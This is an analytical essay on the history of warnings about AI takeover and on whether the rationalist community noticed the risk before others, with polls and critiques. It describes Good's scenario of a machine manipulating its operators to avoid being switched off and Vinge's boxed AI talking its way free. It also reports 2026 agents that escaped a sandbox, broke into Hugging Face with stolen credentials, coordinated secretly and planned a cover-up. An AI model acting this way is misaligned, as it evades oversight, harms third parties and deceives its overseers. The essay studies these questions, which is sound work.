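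Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was an insider to automation, if not quite to computing. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) warned that learning machines may develop strategies their programmers did not foresee, at rates that baffle them. He also worried about a machine that achieves exactly the goal it was given. If a general trains a machine on a war game whose scoring rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival. Wiener compared this to the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he can't make it stop.

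Wiener's example doesn't require the machine to improve itself or seize power. It also counters the usual reassurance of the day, that a computer can only do what people tell it to do, because the danger in the war game comes from the machine doing what it was told. In 1974 the philosopher Laszlo Versenyi discussed a related puzzle of Wiener's, that people want machines to be both independent and obedient. He argued that making such a robot safe would take almost infinite knowledge of human purposes, including future ones.

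Good published his best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), while he held posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. It opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", and goes on to a theory of how the brain works that might help someone build one. Its famous line about the last invention includes the condition that the machine be docile, and the paper contains almost nothing else about danger.

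In 1970 Good was much more worried. Some people had suggested standing ready to cut the machine's power. He replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, advise that they be well paid, and choose older men who weren't afraid of losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots, then have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned. Good concluded that people had to watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. He proposed founding an association to consider the matter, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

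Good's reason for starting early was that even if such a machine had only a small chance of arriving soon, its effects would be enormous. The makeup explanation credits the early community with multiplying a small probability by a huge stake in this way, but Good did it thirty years before the Singularity Institute opened.

### The ideas around 1993

Other writers filled in much of what Good had left out. In 1966 a writer named Cade argued that a country would gain so much by handing its decisions to a superhuman machine that rivals would have to do the same or be dominated, and the novel *Colossus* told a similar story that year. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program that spreads between computers learns to improve itself, seeks survival and resources, and fakes its own death to grow in secret. Ryan reached the conclusion of Omohundro's paper on the drives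 of advanced AI 31 years earlier, but as a novelist he didn't have to show that machines with quite different goals would all behave this way, which is the hard part of Omohundro's claim.

Insiders also contributed. Luke lists Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, among those who wrote about misread goals, citing his 1984 afterword to Vinge's story *True Names*. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines "threaten our existence". He argued that humanity should build them anyway, because a culture that stops growing will eventually fall to a virus, an asteroid or some other disaster.

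Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science and also wrote fiction, brought much of this together in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He quoted Good's definition at length and credited people in the 1960s with recognising some of what superhuman intelligence would mean. He also argued that nobody could keep such a machine locked up. He asked readers to picture themselves confined to their house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about 32 seconds of the masters' time, and over several years the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Yudkowsky's AI-box games tested much the same idea nine years later.

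| | Inside computing? | Takeover | Misread goals | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | No | Yes | No | In part |
| Čapek, 1921 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Williamson, 1947 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Turing, 1951 | Yes | Yes | No | In part |
| Wiener, 1960 | Neighbouring field | No | Yes | No |
| Good, 1959–1970 | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Vinge, 1993 | Yes, as a teacher | Yes | Little | Yes |

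All three parts were in print by 1960, and insiders had supplied much of them. We can also trace how some of the ideas passed from person to person. Turing cited Butler, Good discussed Turing's work, Vinge quoted Good, Bostrom wrote to Vinge, and Minsky was on the extropians' mailing list.

### Whether the films had already told everyone

Some effective altruists who doubt their movement's influence argue that anyone who went to the cinema had already met the idea of a machine that turns on people, in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999). They ask what a book like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds.

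This case has some merit, because *2001* presented the off-switch problem in a form that millions of people understood. The ship's computer learns that the crew plan to disconnect it and starts killing them. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reports that the film's director, Stanley Kubrick, consulted Good, one of the scientists. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* repeats the common view that Butler's letter inspired the war against machines in the *Dune* novels.

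But the films are a poor guide to the argument. Luke left *The Terminator* out of his timeline because he could think of no new idea in it. Williamson and Wiener had already explained why a machine can be dangerous without hating us. The film's machines regard people as a threat and attack them, so a viewer could easily conclude that a machine without hatred is safe.

The idea's fame may even have done harm. In 2004 the philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called Turing's vision of machines taking control "now hackneyed" and "comic-strip stuff". By then he had presumably seen the idea in so many comics and films that it was hard to take seriously as a forecast. In 1965 Good had already found it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction. If other scholars reacted like Copeland, the films spread the idea but made it less respectable, which would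 help explain why experts were later embarrassed by it. One editor's remark is thin evidence for that, though it fits what Matthews wrote about his own bias against anything that resembled futurism.

### Why nothing followed

None of these warnings led to a research programme. Turing spoke on national radio and Wiener published in *Science*, so obscurity can't be the reason. The Marginalian (2019) notes that Wiener's last book on the subject, *God & Golem, Inc.*, won a National Book Award after his death in 1964. Wiener was unlucky with *The Machine Age*, an essay on smart machines that the *New York Times* invited him to write in 1949. It lay unpublished in an MIT archive until a researcher found it in December 2012.

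The reception of Turing's ideas suggests a better explanation. In June 1949, after the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson gave a lecture against thinking machines, Turing told *The Times* that he saw no reason why a machine should not compete with the human intellect in any field, and joked about machines writing sonnets for other machines. The *British Medical Journal* commented that he probably "did not mean this to be taken too seriously". Max Newman, his sponsor at Manchester, wrote to the same journal to calm things down, suggesting that work within mathematics was the most promising. The philosopher Wolfe Mays later compared Turing to Frankenstein.

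Most of these critics were disputing whether machines could think, so they never got to the question of what to do if machines could. Good (1962) recalled that when Turing was writing about thinking machines, most scientists denied that intelligent machinery was feasible, and that speakers at computing conferences often repeated that a computer just follows its program unless it breaks down. Wiener got the same reply within months from Arthur Samuel, whose draughts-playing program was among the first that learned. Samuel wrote in *Science* that a machine has no intentions beyond those its programmer gives it.

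These writers' own priorities also mattered. Butler seems to have been playing with the idea. Turing wanted to build the machines, and he died in 1954. Wiener felt the moral problem keenly but didn't think scientists could stop the technology. In a passage reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he wrote that he and his colleagues could only hand their science over to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". He also considered the trade unions, but found they didn't welcome people with broad scientific training. Good came closest to having a programme. He was still writing about machine ethics in 1982, when he suggested building the machine first and asking it to solve the philosophical problems. So at least one person kept at the subject for over twenty years, but he lacked colleagues who would work on it with him.

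AI's slow progress also discouraged people from studying how to control superhuman machines. Good had thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and other researchers made similar predictions. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's research council that the field had fallen far short of them, and the council cut funding for AI research. Anyone who then proposed to study the control of such machines would have been planning for a success that AI researchers no longer expected.

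Disappointment with AI's progress can only partly explain why nobody organised earlier. Turing and Wiener raised the risk before the disappointment, when hopes were high, and nobody organised then either. The Singularity Institute opened in 2000, when AI was still nowhere near what Good had forecast for the twentieth century. Its founders carried on despite the same discouraging evidence, and the community's unusual makeup may help explain why.

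### How much of the premise survives

Darwin's work met a similar objection. Early in 1863 a writer in Butler's New Zealand newspaper argued that Darwin's theory was old news because his grandfather Erasmus Darwin and others had already said something like it. A correspondent signing himself A. M. replied that the grandfather's remark was at most the germ of the theory, and asked how "this discovery of the egg" could "invalidate the excellence of the chicken". He also asked whether anyone before Darwin had set out the theory in a clear and connected form, and whether years of work had ever brought it to the full attention of scientists.

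By A. M.'s standard, the community did add something. Good, Wiener and Ryan each had pieces of the argument, but nobody on Luke's timeline assembled them, answered objections at length and then persuaded others to make a career of working on the problem. The comparison with Darwin is still too generous to the community. Darwin had spent twenty years collecting evidence, while Yudkowsky and Bostrom had no advanced machines to study and mostly contributed reasoning and recruitment.

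The premise that the community noticed the danger when institutions did not is false if noticing means stating the danger. It is about half true if noticing means arguing for it, because the main steps of the argument were in print before 1993, but the connected case was not. It holds up well if noticing means keeping people working on the problem. Luke collected ideas, not organisations, so the absence of Good's association from his timeline proves little. GiveWell's short list of organisations from 2015 is better evidence. Luke also noted that new ideas came much faster after 1993, once interest had grown, though he was a member of the community and hardly neutral.

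### Whether the forerunners were unusual too

A defender of the makeup explanation can point out that the forerunners were odd as well. After Turing's death, Jefferson described him as "so unconventional, so non-conformist to the general pattern". The front matter of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* describes him as a child prodigy. Good, like many LessWrong users, was a Bayesian, meaning that he treated beliefs as probabilities to revise as evidence comes in. According to a Gizmodo portrait, he gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from any new data that arose.

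The general claim that people noticed the risk because they were odd explains very little. Great mathematicians are often unconventional, and biographers like to record it. To test the claim, we would need to know how many equally eccentric scientists of 1950 never considered the risk, and nobody has counted them. If "unusual" covers a satirical sheep farmer, a codebreaker and a child prodigy, it covers almost anyone who has said something new. Conventional people could see the danger too. In 1949 Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, wrote to *The Times* urging responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme and warning that even materialists would have to guard against "the possible hostility of the machines".

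The claim is stronger if it is about an unusual group rather than unusual individuals. Turing and Good both thought that a machine could in principle do whatever a brain does, and Good thought a small chance of an enormous effect deserved immediate attention. The early community shared both views, which plausibly help a person see the problem. But Good held them in 1970 and still couldn't get the association he wanted. If the community's makeup made the difference after 2000, it must have been because there were enough like-minded people to read, fund and answer one another. For a man on his own, being unusual could be a handicap. In 1952, while facing prosecution for homosexuality, Turing wrote to a friend that he feared people would use this syllogism in future: "Turing believes machines think. Turing lies with men. Therefore machines do not think."

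## The case that capable AI would have alerted people anyway

When Good asked for an association in 1970, the best chess programs played at the level of a club amateur. Perhaps people ignore a danger from AI while AI is weak and start worrying once it is strong. If so, the early community's makeup made little difference. Its members worried first, but they hardly changed when everyone else started worrying.

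The dates seem to support the view that capable AI would have alerted people anyway. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and within two years famous scientists were warning about AI in the press. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within about six months Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the people most responsible for modern neural networks, had publicly said they were worried.

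But the community's arguments were spreading in the same years, so we need to know what these scientists had heard as well as what they had seen. Suppose a scientist hears the argument for ten years without being persuaded, then changes his mind when AI systems improve. The improvement triggered the change, but he might have drawn a different conclusion from it if he had never heard the argument.

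### The panel that was not worried

AI researchers formally examined the question in 2008 and 2009. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. It met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering in 1975. The panel discussed an intelligence explosion, and most members doubted that it would happen or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. They suggested that scientists explain to the public why they were comfortable, but they also wanted more research on predicting the behaviour of complex systems.

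These scientists met the argument when no AI system looked remotely threatening, and it didn't persuade them, as we'd expect if progress in AI matters most. The panel also complicates Karnofsky's conclusion that the experts were silent because they had never engaged with the argument, since some had engaged briefly and said publicly that the dramatic outcomes were unlikely. The panel led to more work when Horvitz went on to fund a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford in 2014, but that study covered law, privacy and jobs as well as control of AI.

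### Russell, Hawking and the 2014 article

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, is the best, though imperfect, evidence that a respected insider would have raised the alarm without the community. The textbook's first edition, in 1995, ended by asking what would happen if AI succeeded, five years before the Singularity Institute opened and long before neural networks worked well. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he recalls telling a London audience in 2013 that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history, and he spoke about the risk that year on a panel at a major AI conference. He had met the community's ideas by then, because the textbook's 2009 edition discussed Yudkowsky's proposals for friendly AI, but he had first asked the question himself.

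In April 2014, a few months before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Russell published an article with Stephen Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They used the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a superintelligent machine, to ask whether people were taking AI seriously enough. They pointed to self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and phone assistants, and warned that AI's long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

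It takes an argument to get from phone assistants to human extinction. "Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines" (2014) took its argument from Good and Vinge, and said that little serious research was being done on the problem outside four small institutes. Two of these were MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Jaan Tallinn, who had funded MIRI when it was called the Singularity Institute, co-founded the other two, one of them with Tegmark. The article came out before *Superintelligence*, but Tegmark, who co-wrote it, was already working with one of the community's donors.

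In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Stephen Hawking gave his best-known warning that December, when the BBC asked him about the software that predicted his words as he typed. He said simple AI had been very useful to him, but full AI could end the human race.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark and Tallinn had founded, published an open letter that thousands of people signed. The letter was a mild call for research to make AI reliable and beneficial, but the attached list of research priorities was bolder. It discussed systems that would resist being switched off, and cited work on "corrigibility", MIRI's term for designing a machine to accept correction. Many AI researchers disliked the publicity. Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer machines to worrying about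 overpopulation on Mars.

### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and he gave two reasons for changing his mind, both about the technology. Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which he had expected to take much longer. He had also come to think that digital systems have an advantage over brains, because thousands of copies of one network can each learn something different and then share what they learned.

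Hinton had known the argument for years, though. In 2015 he told Bostrom at the Royal Society in London that he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070. According to the *New Yorker*, Bostrom asked why he carried on with the research, and Hinton said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He already accepted that such machines might be dangerous, and in 2023 he changed his estimate of when they would arrive.

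Bengio's exposure was longer and more personal. One of his master's students at Montreal had gone into the field because he feared extinction from AI. By the student's account, Bengio thought in 2015 that the public alarm came from people reading too much science fiction, and the two argued about it in a 66-reply thread on the lab's mailing list. Bengio objected that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent. Over the next year or so, he came to accept that a few people should work on the problem. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause, and wrote that human-level AI, which he had thought was decades or centuries away, might take only five to twenty years.

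Progress in AI triggered Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's changes of mind. The argument for existential risk had reached both men about eight years earlier, in 2015, but hadn't been enough to persuade them. Progress alone wasn't enough either, since Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them for the same work, saw the same systems and remained unworried. Russell (2023) combined progress with the argument when he testified to the US Senate that July, saying that progress was extremely rapid and that researchers didn't understand how large language models work inside.

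Bengio's student may have helped in another way. He recalls that researchers discussed the risk after *Superintelligence* mainly because they felt they had to defend their field in public. He says the book persuaded few of them but made them state their reasons. Many said that real AI was too far off, an objection that would no longer hold once they expected it sooner.

### The attack on Hugging Face

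The events of 2026 are the best test so far of the view that capable AI would have alerted people anyway. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers so they could do better on the test. In August, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on boards they had set up without permission, and about 700 had joined the attack. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* adds that the agents also planned a cover-up, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own agents.

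Politicians reacted within days. The New Republic's *ChatGPT's Daring Escape Forces Dems to Pick a Path on AI Legislation* quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren calling the breach a "wake-up call", and describes two bills introduced in the House that week. One would require big AI companies to plan for catastrophic risks and submit to outside audits, and the other would require a way to shut down their most powerful models. Such bills take more than two days to draft, and Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsored the first, said the news had sped up talks already under way. Members of Congress had introduced 112 bills on AI by September 2025, and none had passed.

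The second shock came on 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, gave up his equity and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Several Anthropic employees backed him publicly. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, counted dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, calling for urgent action. House Republican leaders showed no such urgency. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility.

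Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence for the progress view than the attack is. He was reporting what people inside the laboratories believe, and many of them had learned to think about extinction from the community. Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, had worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic. People took Coxon's words seriously because he was an insider who made a personal sacrifice to say them, but some of the ideas had first come into the companies from outsiders.

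Lawmakers' reasons for concern are mixed. The claim that Casar took up the concern from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is second-hand, but the book's influence on Rep. Sherman is on record. Before the July attack, his office wrote in *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* that the book's title sums up the risk and that Soares advised on the bill. Besides the book, Sherman cites a paper in *Nature* on models that deceive and cheat, and Sam Altman's forecast that AI will surpass people within a few years.

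In September, Casar and Bernie Sanders introduced a stronger bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would outlaw any system able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity" and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator is working. In WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), Casar described superintelligence as AI that people can't control and that can defy an order to switch off. Good discussed this same off-switch problem in 1970, and the community developed it.

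The vocabulary has spread further than the ideas. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Donald Trump, speaking at the United Nations the day before, promised to "encourage superintelligence" and ordered American officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He seemed unaware that the word already had a technical meaning.

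Other informed people followed the same events that summer and saw no sign of extinction. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, has argued since 2023 that talk of doom advertises the software by making it sound powerful. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, compared being asked to rebut one account of the attack to being asked to prove that the Cookie Monster isn't real. The Nation's writer finds the marketing theory hard to reconcile with a man who quits and attacks his employer, and that objection seems right. But Bender and Gebru show that informed people can draw different conclusions from the same alarming event.

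In November, too, most of the people whose warnings grew sharper came from the small world of AI safety, though Mother Jones notes that some previous sceptics had partly come round. The magazine describes a report in which METR concluded, after 11 weeks at Anthropic, that AI was already making the company's models improve very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Anthropic withheld the most important data. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some of the evidence, taken naively, pointed to extreme superintelligence within a year. OpenAI then published richer data and found only a small speed-up.

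Some of the new warnings came from people further from the community that noticed the risk early. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said people could lose control of self-improving machines. He was responding to an Anthropic mathematician's unverified claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude model. Wang came to AI through a data-labelling business and spoke up after an apparent leap in capability, as we would expect if capable AI would have alerted people anyway. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that by 1 December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a law to slow the development of advanced AI, and critics were calling it too weak.

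### What the polls measured

Public concern rose before any of this. The Nation cites Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of American adults who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. Nearly all of that increase came between December 2022, when the share was 38%, and August 2023, when it was 52%. ChatGPT was released just before the December survey. The share was no higher in 2026 than in 2023.

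Concern about extinction followed a different pattern. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that it rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same progress and the same attack, so if events alone persuaded people, concern should have risen in both. Political loyalties probably affected how people interpreted the news.

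How many people report concern also depends a lot on the wording of the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In an ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, only 33% saw a high risk of extinction, while 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, as the agents had done in July.

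Left to themselves, people worry about things other than existential risk from AI. Chapman University collected the 2026 answers to its annual survey of Americans' fears in the spring, before the attack. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI entered the top ten for the first time, with its harm to the political process third and its harm to the economy seventh. The pollster David Shor, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found in September that AI's importance to voters had grown as much in a week as in the whole previous year, but it still ranked 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

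AI progress seems to attract mass attention without much help, but that attention goes to politics, jobs and hacking. People mostly think about extinction when a pollster or somebody they trust raises it.

### What was ready in 2023

People who credit the community can accept all of this and still reply that the public warnings of 2023 drew on what the community had built. Two statements got the most attention that year. In March the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, citing work by Bostrom, Russell and Tegmark, among others. In May the Center for AI Safety, which had received money from Open Philanthropy, published one sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it. A former student of Bengio's says he proposed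 the statement, and recalls first finding the arguments in obscure corners of the internet.

The community that noticed the risk early also supplied people who test AI systems. Paul Christiano, a longtime LessWrong contributor, founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021. Its evaluation team, which later became METR, checked GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before OpenAI released it. When Britain set up the taskforce that became its AI safety institute, Christiano joined the advisory board and his evaluators worked with the taskforce. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the American institute. Governments could have found other experts, but few others had spent years studying how to tell whether an AI system is dangerous.

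It happened again in 2026. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack. At a Senate hearing on rogue AI that autumn, the witnesses included METR's president, the head of the testing company Apollo Research, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had written on LessWrong for years. An observer whose account Mowshowitz reprints was delighted to hear senators use terms such as "misalignment" and "recursive self-improvement". One senator asked whether Congress should ban recursive self-improvement. In September the Future of Life Institute held an assembly in Washington. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) lists Sanders, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, Steve Bannon and the head of the main American trade union federation among the scheduled speakers. Cirrone's *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (2026) reports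 that Tegmark, who had been trying to raise concern since 2014, thought it was finally breaking through in Washington.

This reply has strong evidence about who acted in 2023 and what they said, but weaker evidence about whether anyone would have acted without the community that noticed the risk early. Britain had a prime minister keen on technology, and 100 million people had tried ChatGPT. The country might well have held a summit anyway, perhaps about jobs, elections and cyberattacks, with extinction lower on the agenda.

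### How many years

We can only estimate how much earlier people took up the danger because of the community, since we have to guess when they would have done so otherwise. Organised work began in 2000, when the Singularity Institute opened. Famous scientists and businessmen first took an interest in 2014, and the general public did in 2023.

If the community had never existed and AI had progressed at the same pace, organised work on the risk might have grown out of the AAAI panel in 2009. I put the chance of that at only 20%, because the panel was reassured. I give a 50% chance that it would have started around 2016, when Russell opened a research centre at Berkeley and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. The remaining 30% is for a start in 2023, after ChatGPT. Counting from 2000, the community's expected lead is then 0.2 × 9 + 0.5 × 16 + 0.3 × 23, or about 17 years.

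| Kind of attention | Actual date | Assumed date without the community | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised work | 2000 | 2009 (20%), 2016 (50%), 2023 (30%) | about 17 years |
| Famous scientists and businessmen | 2014 | 2014 (40%), 2016 (30%), 2023 (30%) | about 3 years |
| Mass attention | 2023 | 2023 (70%), 2026 (30%) | about 1 year |

These percentages are guesses. For organised work, the lead is at least nine years under any mixture of those dates. For famous people, it depends mostly on whether Russell would have written the 2014 article without Tegmark's institute. If he would have, the lead is near zero. If there is only a 10% chance that he would have, with 40% on 2016 and 50% on 2023, the lead is about five years. For mass attention, the lead is small because ChatGPT drew most of that attention. The 30% covers the possibility that the public would have worried about jobs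 in 2023 and thought about losing control only after an event like the July attack.

The weakest assumption is that AI would have progressed at the same pace without the community, since its members helped found some of the leading laboratories. If they brought ChatGPT forward by two years, they also brought forward the date when everyone else would have noticed the risk.

The community's lead depends on what counts as noticing. It had no lead in stating the danger. In arguing for it systematically, the lead could be about five years, the gap between *Superintelligence* and Russell's *Human Compatible*, if Russell would have written his book anyway. In getting institutions to act, the lead is probably a year or two, because Britain held its summit twelve months after ChatGPT's release but could staff its institute with evaluators who already knew the work. The 17 years of organised work involved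 few people, and budgets were still tiny in 2015.

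## The case that the makeup narrowed the view and fed the race

Before 2015, so few people worked on AI existential risk that they could decide among themselves what the danger was. Critics think this did lasting harm. They argue that a like-minded group described the danger in terms of its own hopes and fears, overlooked dangers that didn't fit, and then helped found the companies now building the machines it feared.

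### Utopia and apocalypse

The best-known version of this case comes from Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in these circles and worked on AI safety there. In a 2024 paper, they ask why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do almost any mental task, when nobody has specified what it is for. They attribute this to a set of overlapping movements they call TESCREAL, after the initials of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (working towards the singularity), cosmism (a vision of people merging with machines and spreading into space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority).

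Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises how Gebru and Torres studied the seven movements. They read what leading figures had written, collected investigative reporting on projects and funding, and drew on historical work about eugenics and transhumanism. They argue that all seven movements descend from the eugenics of Francis Galton and his followers, who wanted to improve humanity by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. That programme declined in the 1970s, and Gebru and Torres see a second wave from the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvement within one generation. Transhumanism connects the two waves, since Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, was also a leading British eugenicist.

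Gebru and Torres also find a religious pattern in the movements, in which AGI brings either paradise or doom, and an obsession with IQ that they trace to the eugenicists. The LessWrong census did ask readers for their IQ. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, adds that racism, ableism and other eugenicist attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that companies use the language of safety to evade accountability. If all this is right, the community imagined a godlike machine because its traditions had taught it to want one, and then imagined the machine going wrong, rather than discovering a danger.

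The history of the risk argument doesn't fit Gebru and Torres's account well. Wiener published his warning about misread goals in 1960 and Good his paper on the ultraintelligent machine in 1965, while Globaia's outline of the TESCREAL paper dates the transhumanist movement to the late 1980s. Neither man's argument depends on a view about which people are superior. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* also traces the worry to Wiener's essay, and *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* finds the fear of machines making people redundant in Lukasiewicz's *The Ignorance Explosion*, another work from outside these circles. Gebru and Torres make a stronger case about why some people wanted to build AGI than about why anyone feared it.

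The label has problems too. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether it tells us anything. The futurist David Wood objects in Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* that a hostile critic who searches long enough will find a member of each movement who has said something despicable, and can then blame the rest for it. This is a fair objection to arguing from quotations, but it is weaker against the evidence of shared funders and overlapping membership, which doesn't depend on individual remarks. Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI may not know how close they are to these ideas.

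An idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, report that researchers inside and outside the safety community have made this point, saying that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. But an idea's origin does matter to whether the community noticed the risk. A smoke alarm that goes off every night will also go off on the night of a fire, but it hasn't detected the fire. Likewise, if members were disposed to expect an apocalypse from any powerful technology, their early worry about AI wouldn't count as noticing the risk.

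Yudkowsky's change of mind counts against this suspicion, because he came to fear the machine he had hoped to build. This isn't a full answer to Gebru and Torres, since someone who goes from expecting paradise to expecting doom may just be drawn to extremes. But it does mean the fear was not simply what the movement had wanted to believe.

Another argument in their paper doesn't depend on the history. According to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, engineers can test a system with a specific application but can't properly test one whose uses are undefined. Without a list of what the system should do, they can't design the tests. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the journal issue containing the paper, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that a tool built only to diagnose disease would be much easier to understand and control. Karnofsky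 drew a similar distinction between tools and agents in 2012, so the community had at least encountered this kind of alternative, but it mostly went on discussing how to make a general machine safe.

### A study that began with a list of grants

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, makes a narrower claim about how the community keeps itself going. They call it an epistemic community, meaning one with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research and prize competitions. The paper opens with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, browses the forums and takes a job building language models, then spends her evenings reading forum papers on making them safer.

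In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said her team began in 2022 with the grants made by the FTX Future Fund, a charity set up by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. The people drawn to AI safety had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics, physics or philosophy, and had read the same few books. They posted research on forums without peer review and quickly built on one another's posts. The community also had its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations.

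This is good evidence of how a shared view can sustain itself, since people who doubt the premise have little reason to follow the career advice, and those who stay will tend to agree. It is weaker evidence about the early community, because the study began when funding was at its peak, seven years after that period ended. A list of one donor's grants will also tend to include people who know each other, since donors find applicants through people they trust. The community's boundaries were also looser than the word "community" implies. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors took Future Fund money to be excused from teaching and considered it an ordinary grant. She also used to meet people wearing effective altruism merchandise who said they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the people.

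The critics organised themselves in a similar way. Burrell said that a conference had turned down one of her papers, and that other researchers couldn't get their work on power in AI published. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, recalled reviewers complaining that such papers were too negative about computer scientists. So they put together a special issue, which included Ahmed's paper and the TESCREAL paper, and had the contributors review one another. Both groups were small and had unwelcome ideas, and each built a friendly outlet that helped its ideas survive but left them with fewer hostile readers.

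Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the same exchange on the safety side, where researchers left behind academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) offers a little evidence of what they lost. Navaie coded ten papers and found none that cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. Ten papers and one coder are too few to show much about a field, and the pilot had no comparison group from the rest of machine learning.

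### FTX

Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist who said he had made his fortune to give it away. In November 2022 his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt and the Future Fund dissolved. A jury later convicted him of fraud. People who specialised in unlikely catastrophes had not planned for the loss of this funding.

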